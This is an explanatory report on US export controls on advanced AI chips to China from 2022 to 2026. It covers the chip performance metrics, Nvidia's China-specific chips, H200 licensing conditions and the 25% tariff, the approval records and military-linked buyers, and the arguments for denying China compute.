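# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China: do they work, and can licensed sales last?

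## AI chips, export licences and the rules from 2022 to 2025

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which artificial intelligence (AI) chips companies may sell to China, and it tightened the restrictions for most of the next three years. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications for such sales case by case. Chinese buyers also need Beijing's permission to import the chips, which Beijing has mostly withheld while it builds up China's own chipmakers.

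### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI chip is a processor built to do many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) divides their work into training, in which a developer builds a model from very large amounts of data, and inference, in which the finished model produces answers for users. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel can do much faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. "Compute" usually means the amount of this computing power a company or country has.

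An AI chip needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. To produce each new piece of text, it must read a large share of a language model's billions of stored values from memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, which delivers 4.8 terabytes of data per second. Nvidia describes that as nearly double the capacity of its earlier H100, with 1.4 times the bandwidth. In Nvidia's own benchmark, the H200 ran inference on a 70-billion-parameter model 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The H200 was allowed to handle four times as many requests at once in that test, though room for more requests is one benefit of extra memory.

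No single country makes these chips from start to finish. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design them but own no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them in Taiwan. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which dominate the world market for HBM. TSMC and the memory makers depend on a small group of equipment suppliers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the main ones: ASML of the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon; Tokyo Electron of Japan; and the American companies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. US export law can reach a factory in Taiwan because American firms hold strong positions in both chip design and equipment.

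### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides on licences. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. BIS lists the controlled items and the destinations for which they need an export licence, meaning US government permission for a particular sale to a particular buyer. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei, that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS usually refuses these licences.

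These powers extend to goods made abroad. A foreign-made product falls under US rules if it contains more than a minimal share of American content, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also claim jurisdiction over a chip with no American parts if its maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce it. In 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cover chips that any company made for Huawei with American tools. In 2022 it wrote new versions for advanced computing chips and supercomputers, and in 2024 it applied the same kind of rule to memory. SK Hynix and Samsung make all their chips with American equipment, so their HBM is subject to US licensing even when shipped directly from South Korea to China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's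 Updated Export Controls*.

A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) does not always know whether an order falls under these rules. In 2023 BIS gave foundries a rough guide. They should assume they need a licence, unless they can establish otherwise, if the customer is headquartered in China and the chip or the device around it combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory.

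The "ban" reported in newspapers is formally a licence requirement combined with a policy for reviewing applications. For most of the period since 2022, the policy for advanced chips bound for China has been a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The alternative is case-by-case review, which starts with no presumption either way. The difference matters a great deal in practice, but BIS can switch from one policy to the other by issuing a new regulation, without a vote in Congress.

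Beijing gives permission less formally. When Washington cleared the H200, officials from China's main economic planning agency and its industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many chips they wanted, according to reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

### How the rules measure a chip

A rule that restricts "advanced" chips needs a number to say which chips are advanced. Since 2023 BIS has used total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

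TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the speed printed on a datasheet (in TOPS, or TFLOPS for the floating-point numbers most AI work uses). The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip typically works faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts its different modes on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest counts.

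For the standard version of the H200, Nvidia lists 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits. That figure needs halving. The datasheet from Nvidia (2023) carries the footnote "With sparsity", which refers to a shortcut that doubles the nominal speed by skipping numbers that a developer has set to zero. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut. So:

- at 8 bits, 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 TFLOPS, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832;
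- at 16 bits, 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 TFLOPS, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

A lower-power version of the same chip has a TPP of about 13,400. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) provides an outside check on this arithmetic. It reports a calculation that 12 million TPP, a limit BIS now applies to some foreign data centres, equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP per chip.

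Nvidia made the H20, a weaker chip, for China. Its speed is commonly quoted as 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 2,368. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing power by this measure, though Tom's Hardware puts the difference at roughly six times.

TPP's main weakness as a measure of a chip's usefulness is that it leaves out memory. Nvidia greatly reduced the H20's arithmetic performance but kept its memory fast so that it would suit inference. The H20 has about one-seventh of the H200's TPP, but it is much more than one-seventh as useful to a company serving a finished model to customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now takes memory into account. In January 2026 it moved chips to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below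 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

### October 2022: the first controls

Before 2022 Washington mostly restricted named Chinese companies, above all Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began restricting a whole class of technology for all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the change on the grounds that the Chinese government was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning, and track and monitor its own citizens. It added that a list of forbidden buyers was no longer enough because, under a policy known as military-civil fusion, Beijing works to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, and exporters often cannot tell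 where a product will end up.

The rule covered chipmaking machines as well as chips. According to CSIS, Washington first blocked the chips, then the software and machinery to design and make them, and finally the components China would need to build such machinery itself. BIS put all of this into force within two weeks. A year later, it argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

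The 2022 rule covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed multiplied by bit length, a measure BIS later renamed TPP, had to reach 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some technical sense, since training a large model takes thousands of chips in constant communication, but it also meant designers could take a chip outside the rule by reducing only its data exchange rate.

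### Chips built to fall below the line

Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Within months the company was selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800. It had slowed the connection between these chips to 400 gigabytes per second, which put them outside the rule regardless of their processing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

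BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that without this measure, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together did the same work. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now came under the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92. Below these thresholds, BIS created a second tier for chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For some of these, an exporter could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence.

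The same rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they placed their orders.

*All In* (2023), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, interpreted the October rule as a warning to chip designers: "don't even bother" with a high-performance chip for China, because the rules would catch up. Nvidia still announced the H20 and two less powerful chips for China in November 2023, the month the rule took effect. The H20's TPP was 2,368, just below the 2,400 line, so only a density of 3.2 or more would have brought it under the rule, and Nvidia sold it in China without a licence until April 2025.

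| Chip | TPP | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Above 4,800 | Outside: slow connection to other chips | Controlled |
| H20 | About 2,370 | Outside: too little processing power | Outside: just below the lower line |
| H200 | 15,832 | Controlled | Controlled |

The two evasions were of different kinds, though some critics treat the whole story as a failure of drafting. The H800 had a lower connection speed than the H100 but was still a first-rate chip for training. To make the H20, Nvidia had to give up most of the H100's processing power. The 2023 rule therefore restricted chips for training as BIS intended, but it left a chip well suited to inference on sale. This gap mattered more as the use of AI models spread.

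### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024 the Biden administration had restricted exports of HBM to China and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. But Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips directly could still rent them in data centres in third countries or get them through resellers there.

The administration responded on 15 January 2025, in its last week, with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy unlimited numbers of chips. Licence applications for exports to China, Russia, North Korea and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial. Companies in most other countries could import chips up to a cap on total computing power, or apply for advance approval for a data centre. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the stored values that make up a trained model) of the most advanced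 closed American systems.

The middle group's more than 100 countries, many of them on good terms with Washington, objected to the rule, as did Nvidia and AMD. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations a message that they could not necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission complained that some EU members were in the middle group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. Officials promised a replacement.

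Formally repealing the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. The Commerce Department circulated a draft rule on AI chip exports in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. A former official quoted in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* attributed the withdrawal to disagreement inside the administration. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations throughout, but BIS declined to enforce it. The repeal came on 19 November 2026, in a new rule on remote access to chips. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises the new rule.

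### The H20 reversal and the H200 announcement

The second Trump administration began by tightening controls on chip sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, which Nvidia had designed to need no licence, now required one, and this in effect stopped sales. The administration had reversed its decision by July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

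David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended the reversal by arguing that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into developing its own. Critics were as troubled by how the sale was arranged as by the sale itself. Washington had long refused to bargain over national security controls, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials were concerned it was now negotiating them in exchange for trade concessions or revenue. The arrangement was also legally uncertain, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence. The revenue depended on Chinese customers buying the chips, and Beijing soon steered them away from the H20.

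In December 2025, Trump applied the same idea to a much stronger chip. He announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government, and that AMD and Intel could expect similar treatment. This time the White House planned to collect the money as an import duty, charged when the chips arrived in the United States from Taiwan. They would undergo a security review there before going on to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the Rubin generation after them, stayed off limits. The government had decided to restrict a chip with a TPP of about 2,400 only eight months before it decided to permit one with nearly 16,000.

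### Whether controls work and whether a policy can last

Whether the controls work and whether licensed sales can last are separate questions, and evidence on one often doesn't help answer the other. Whether the controls work depends on the aim they are judged against. In 2022 BIS wrote mainly about weapons and surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States also wanted to keep its lead in chips and AI and to slow the growth of Chinese competitors. The controls could achieve one of these aims and fail at another, because a weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips, which smugglers can supply, while a company that trains leading models and serves them to the public needs hundreds of thousands. The relevant evidence is how much computing power China has, what its developers do with it, and how quickly its factories can replace what it cannot buy.

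How long a policy lasts depends on who has the power to end it. The Diffusion Rule ended before anyone could learn whether it worked. The effective ban on the H20 lasted about three months, from April to July 2025, which was too short to have noticeably helped or hurt Chinese AI. Even if licensed sales of the H200 achieve everything their supporters hope, Congress could vote to end them, BIS could issue a new regulation, or Chinese customs officers could be told to turn the chips away.

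## How the United States licenses H200 sales and who was approved

Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025 did not make any sale legal, because exporters still needed a licence for each one and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumed that it would refuse. On 15 January 2026, a new BIS rule moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. BIS issued the rule in final form without asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, and expected it to bring about 100 more licence applications a year. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, argued in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that H200 sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

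### Which sales qualify

The rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second are much closer to the specifications of AMD's MI325X than to those of the H200. AMD lists the MI325X at about 2,615 TFLOPS at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS names both chips as examples of those it is willing to consider. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

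Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. As the law firm Covington points out in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips if a seller ships them to China from another country or if one Chinese company passes them to another. It also applies when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre abroad. On paper, then, a Chinese cloud company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

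### What the exporter has to certify

To sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia, as the exporter, applies for a license through BIS's online system. It attaches a set of certifications or commits to supplying them before the chips leave the United States. If it does neither, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

Several of the certifications protect American customers. Nvidia has to show that it has enough supply to export H200s without delaying any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of its advanced chips. It also has to certify that production for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise go to equally or more advanced chips for American users. This is a serious requirement because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so extra orders for one could displace the other.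 Compliance is hard to check from outside, since Nvidia and TSMC know how they divide up production and BIS depends largely on the data Nvidia submits.

There is a cap on volume as well:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The formula compares shipments of the same chip to China and to American customers, and the American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. BIS states the cap as a number of chips in its introduction to the rule and as total TPP in the binding text, but the limit is the same for any one version of a chip. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China.

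As a useful side effect, the cap stops Nvidia from using this policy to sell another chip designed only for China, like the H800, because a chip with no American sales has a limit of zero. But the cap is looser than it may sound, because American sales from 2024 count towards the total even though American buyers have since moved on to newer chips. In a given year, Nvidia could send more H200s to China than it sells at home and still comply.

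The remaining certifications concern the buyer. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that no organisation on the Entity List is a party to the deal. None of these users may have remote access to the chips either. Nvidia must also send BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers and physically secures its data centre. If the buyer rents out computing power, the application must name any intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

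Under the license conditions, a buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's permission to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the license application. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. On a literal reading, it would need BIS's permission to publish a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS would probably struggle to enforce this, because a published model carries no reliable trace of the chips that trained it.

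BIS and the other departments that review export licences then decide. Under the rule, they can reject an application even if it meets every condition, and BIS can check the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate". After approval, an independent laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It picks the sample itself and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. This would catch an exporter passing off a stronger chip as an H200, but it does not check who uses the chips in China.

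Chinese buyers suggested edits to at least a draft of the terms. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described the process to congressional investigators on 2 December 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter proposed national security conditions for H200 sales. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, combined their edits into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) says it was unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits. Regulators often ask companies whether a proposed condition is workable, but this consultation was unusual because it took place in private,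 through the seller, with the companies that the conditions were supposed to constrain.

### The 25% tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but licensed chips have to pass through the United States before going to China. This is because, under the BIS rule, direct exports from Taiwan face a presumption of denial and the laboratory has to test the chips in the United States. There is also a financial reason, since the route allows the government to collect a 25% tariff on the chips' value, as reported in The New York Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

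The BIS rule contains no charge. Trump imposed the tariff in a separate proclamation of 14 January, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), the tariff applies to a narrow set of chips, and products containing them, that are not intended for use in the United States. US customs law normally refunds most of a duty if the importer later exports the goods. Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that this tariff does not qualify for that refund, known as drawback.

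H200 sales to China and the tariff revenue from them have been modest so far. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford, Bloomberg) reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from these sales in the three months to October 2026. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would come to about $600 million.

The tariff looks like an attempt to get around the bans on export taxes and licence fees, which had cast doubt on the legality of the earlier 15% charge for H20 sales. The importer pays the tariff when the chips arrive, under an import law, and the payment is formally separate from the licence.

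A challenger would argue that the tariff is really an export tax. Chips that stay in the United States can enter free of the tariff, chips that leave get no refund, and the BIS rule effectively closes the direct route to China. The administration also presented the payment as the price of permission to sell. JD Supra (2026), which publishes law firms' commentary, describes Trump's December announcement as allowing the sales in exchange for a 25% fee. *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), in which the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo, is a partial precedent. Because the tax rose with the cargo's value, the court did not accept that it was a fee for services the exporter had used. A charge of 25% of a chip's value has the same weakness. But the harbour tax applied openly to exports, and here a court would first have to agree that a tariff charged when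 chips enter the country can count as a tax on exporting them.

Section 232 covers imports that threaten national security, so it is also hard to use it to justify this tariff, which exempts imports that Americans will use and charges those that are only passing through. Nvidia and AMD have the most obvious right to sue, but they seem unlikely to do so because they need licences from the same government that collects the money.

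### What BIS approved by May 2026

Approvals started slowly. In February, David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that to his knowledge BIS had not yet approved any H200 sales (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*). Approvals then sped up sharply. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to move faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

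On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export licence records covering December 2025 to 11 May 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Licence information is normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets the committee publish it if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

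| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Added to the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| All others | About 2.3 million | About 608,000 | – |
| Total | More than 3.4 million | 879,868 | – |

BIS had therefore approved about 26% of what the companies sought. Some of the other 74% may still have been pending in May rather than rejected. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive approval.

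The requests were also very large relative to the cap. To ship 3.4 million chips within the cap, Nvidia and AMD would need to have sold about 6.8 million of the same models in the United States. The 879,868 approved chips would require about 1.76 million US sales, which is much more plausible.

An approval only permits a sale, and Kessler told the committee in July that "very few" H200s had been shipped. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them to China, even where it held a licence. The halt may not be permanent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December that the company should be able to sell to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

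### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The most criticized figure was the share of approvals that went to companies on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on it, and together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

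The 31% figure is correct, but it includes three companies that were not yet on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. Only Tencent was on the list then, and its share was 17%. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after the period that the records cover. Eastland and Ford report that the Pentagon had briefly added all three in February before it withdrew the list, so the Commerce Department had some warning about them.

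The listing also has less legal force than many headlines implied, because it does not ban exports and the BIS rule does not mention it. The rule excludes organisations on the separate Entity List, as well as military users and uses. A BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements, and that the records reflect a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about both approvals and rejections. Nvidia said that its limited shipments were legal and authorised, and that the approvals came with strict conditions after a process lasting more than half a year. AMD said it complies with US export law.

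McGuire's complaint was about the quality of the review, whereas these replies answer the charge that BIS broke its own rule. The treatment of Tencent and Alibaba reveals more about that quality than the 31% does. BIS approved everything Tencent asked for, although the Pentagon had listed the company more than a year earlier. It approved only about 8% of what Alibaba asked for, when Alibaba was not formally listed. BIS may have had good reasons, such as the size of Alibaba's request, but the Pentagon's judgement evidently did not determine its decisions.

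The approvals' effect on the Chinese military is harder to judge. Tencent, which runs China's main messaging app and a large games business, could put 150,000 chips to commercial use without any military customers. But a cloud company can switch a chip from one customer's work to another's in moments without anyone outside the company noticing. Witnesses told House members at a January hearing that keeping privately bought chips from helping the military would be nearly impossible because Chinese companies ultimately answer to the Communist Party, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* (2026). If they are right, screening individual buyers can't achieve much, whichever list BIS uses. However, their argument counts against every chip sale to China, including sales of much weaker chips, and it doesn't show how much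 military work Chinese cloud companies do.

### New Matrix, Maginfra and other companies in the applications

Another company may build Nvidia's chips into servers before they reach a large buyer like Alibaba. The House Foreign Affairs Committee calls two of the companies proposed for this work, New Matrix and Maginfra, possible fronts for chip smuggling. The committee says Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use them.

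The New York Times reports that New Matrix and Maginfra both passed the Commerce Department's review. When its reporters visited the address given by New Matrix, which was then 17 months old, they found an empty office in a Beijing industrial park, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The park's managers had no record of the company. At Maginfra's address, reporters found a small locked room with a few desks, and the building's receptionists had never heard of the company.

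An empty office is weak evidence, because many legitimate companies register at addresses where nobody works. The two companies' links to firms on the Entity List are more serious. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the US government listed in 2024 for helping Beijing acquire sensitive chip technology. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, a server maker listed for working with the Chinese military, and analysts told the newspaper they believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur. These links don't show that either company has smuggled chips, but they do suggest a gap in the review. The Entity List names particular organisations, so a new company with the same people behind it can pass a check that only compares names.

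The newspaper found similar connections among approved buyers. Several executives of Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology are relatives of the founder of Range Intelligent Computing, which provides cloud services for a satellite programme run by a provincial defence bureau. Another buyer, Shanghai Jiatang, grew out of a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the military.

*House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, reports that Nvidia also asked on 6 April to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Hong Kong company whose ultimate parent owns 80% of a manufacturer of radar and missile components. It quotes the committee's finding that the risk of diversion was listed as "low" in every Nvidia and AMD application. Diversion means the movement of a chip to a buyer or use that its licence does not allow. Officials cannot use this rating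 to tell applications apart, because it is the same for a web company that serves hundreds of millions of people and a firm with a missile supplier in its corporate family.

Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered at all, according to the committee. This makes some sense if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, because a chip that moves from one Chinese company to another leaves the total unchanged. But BIS wrote its conditions mostly about particular users, and it reviews transfers between companies inside China under a presumption of denial. Most of the promises about customers that Nvidia has to collect would be unnecessary if diversion within China did not matter.

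### Nvidia chips at military-linked universities

The best public evidence that Nvidia chips reach institutions with military ties comes from Chinese procurement notices. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The clearest case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026, it bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000).

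Its cybersecurity school had already signed two seven-month contracts in January, each for access to a server with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error). BIS had approved no H200 sales by February, so these chips almost certainly did not come from the licensing programme. They must have reached the suppliers some other way or been in data centres outside China. The notices give little information about where the rented servers were. The source of the two chips bought in October is less clear, because a few licensed H200s had arrived by then.

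Military-linked universities also bought or rented older chips that no licence covers. Beihang University, which does research for military aviation and space programmes, bought four A800s in April. That month, an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical paid for computing services that required at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers use such simulations to design aircraft and missiles, but also bridges and pumps. The university bought its two H200s for its school of management. The records prove that military-linked universities can get restricted chips, but not that anyone has used the chips to design a weapon.

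The quantities are tiny next to the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent. At this scale the licensing policy makes little difference, because a laboratory that needs eight H200s could already rent them before BIS approved any sales. The licence conditions matter more for a military project that needs thousands of chips working together, which small resellers would struggle to supply but a large cloud company could easily provide. To detect such a project, BIS would have to rely on the cloud company to name its remote users truthfully, because American officials cannot inspect a data centre in China without Beijing's cooperation.

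## The case for denying China advanced chips

If American officials cannot see what happens to a chip inside a Chinese data centre, the simplest remedy is not to sell it. Many supporters of denial also make a broader argument, which would apply even if every Chinese buyer kept its promises. They argue that AI progress depends mainly on compute, that China cannot make enough good chips, and that the United States and its allies control the supply of better ones. They also expect advanced AI to matter a great deal to military power, so they conclude that each chip sold to China narrows a lead the United States would otherwise keep.

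Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for denying China advanced chips before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, the day before the H200 rule took effect. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026), he compared selling China the chips to handing it the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet.

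### Why compute matters most

Pottinger granted that China has brilliant engineers, plenty of data, abundant electricity and well-designed applications, but he called its lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that stops it from overtaking the United States. McGuire goes further in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in every ingredient of AI except computing hardware. If he is right, selling China advanced chips would remove the only thing holding it back, which strengthens his case for denying them.

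Some supporters of strict controls think Chinese developers face obstacles besides a lack of chips. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, says these developers also lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a shortage of chips is hard to offset with better methods, because finding those methods also takes compute. On this view, a company with more chips finds more of them because it can run more experiments, and it can increasingly use its own models to speed up the search. Meanwhile, McGuire estimates that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

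Pottinger's best evidence came from Chinese researchers who had spoken at a Tsinghua University summit four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the compute gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening. These researchers know their own companies' constraints better than anyone in Washington does, but companies that want Beijing to let them import chips also have a reason to stress the shortage.

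### Who controls the supply

McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. He expects the best American chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. He also expects Huawei's total output of computing power to be only a few per cent of Nvidia's. He attributes this mainly to the controls on chipmaking equipment.

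Those controls depend on allies. David Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, told senators in June that the clearest success was extreme ultraviolet lithography, the Dutch technology for printing the finest circuits. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), he says cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making the most advanced chips at scale. But Feith and Pottinger complain that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China other machines and service them in ways that American companies cannot. If China can keep buying the machines, denying it finished chips only delays its progress, so most supporters of denial also want tighter equipment controls.

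### From AI models to military power

Pottinger told the committee that H200s would improve China's nuclear weapons, surveillance, cyber operations, drones and biological warfare, among other things. He did not estimate how many chips any of these would take. Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then Trump's nominee to lead US Cyber Command, agreed that China wants advanced chips to develop AI-enhanced weapons faster, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026).

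Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also points to its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

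These examples involve the military use of finished models, which is harder to prevent than the military use of chips. Even if Tencent kept every military customer out of its data centre, the army could still adopt a model trained there. The licence conditions on model weights would do little to stop this, since BIS could hardly enforce them. Mast said in June that compute entering China for civilian purposes "is the same compute that goes into China for military use" (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *JUST IN* (2026)).

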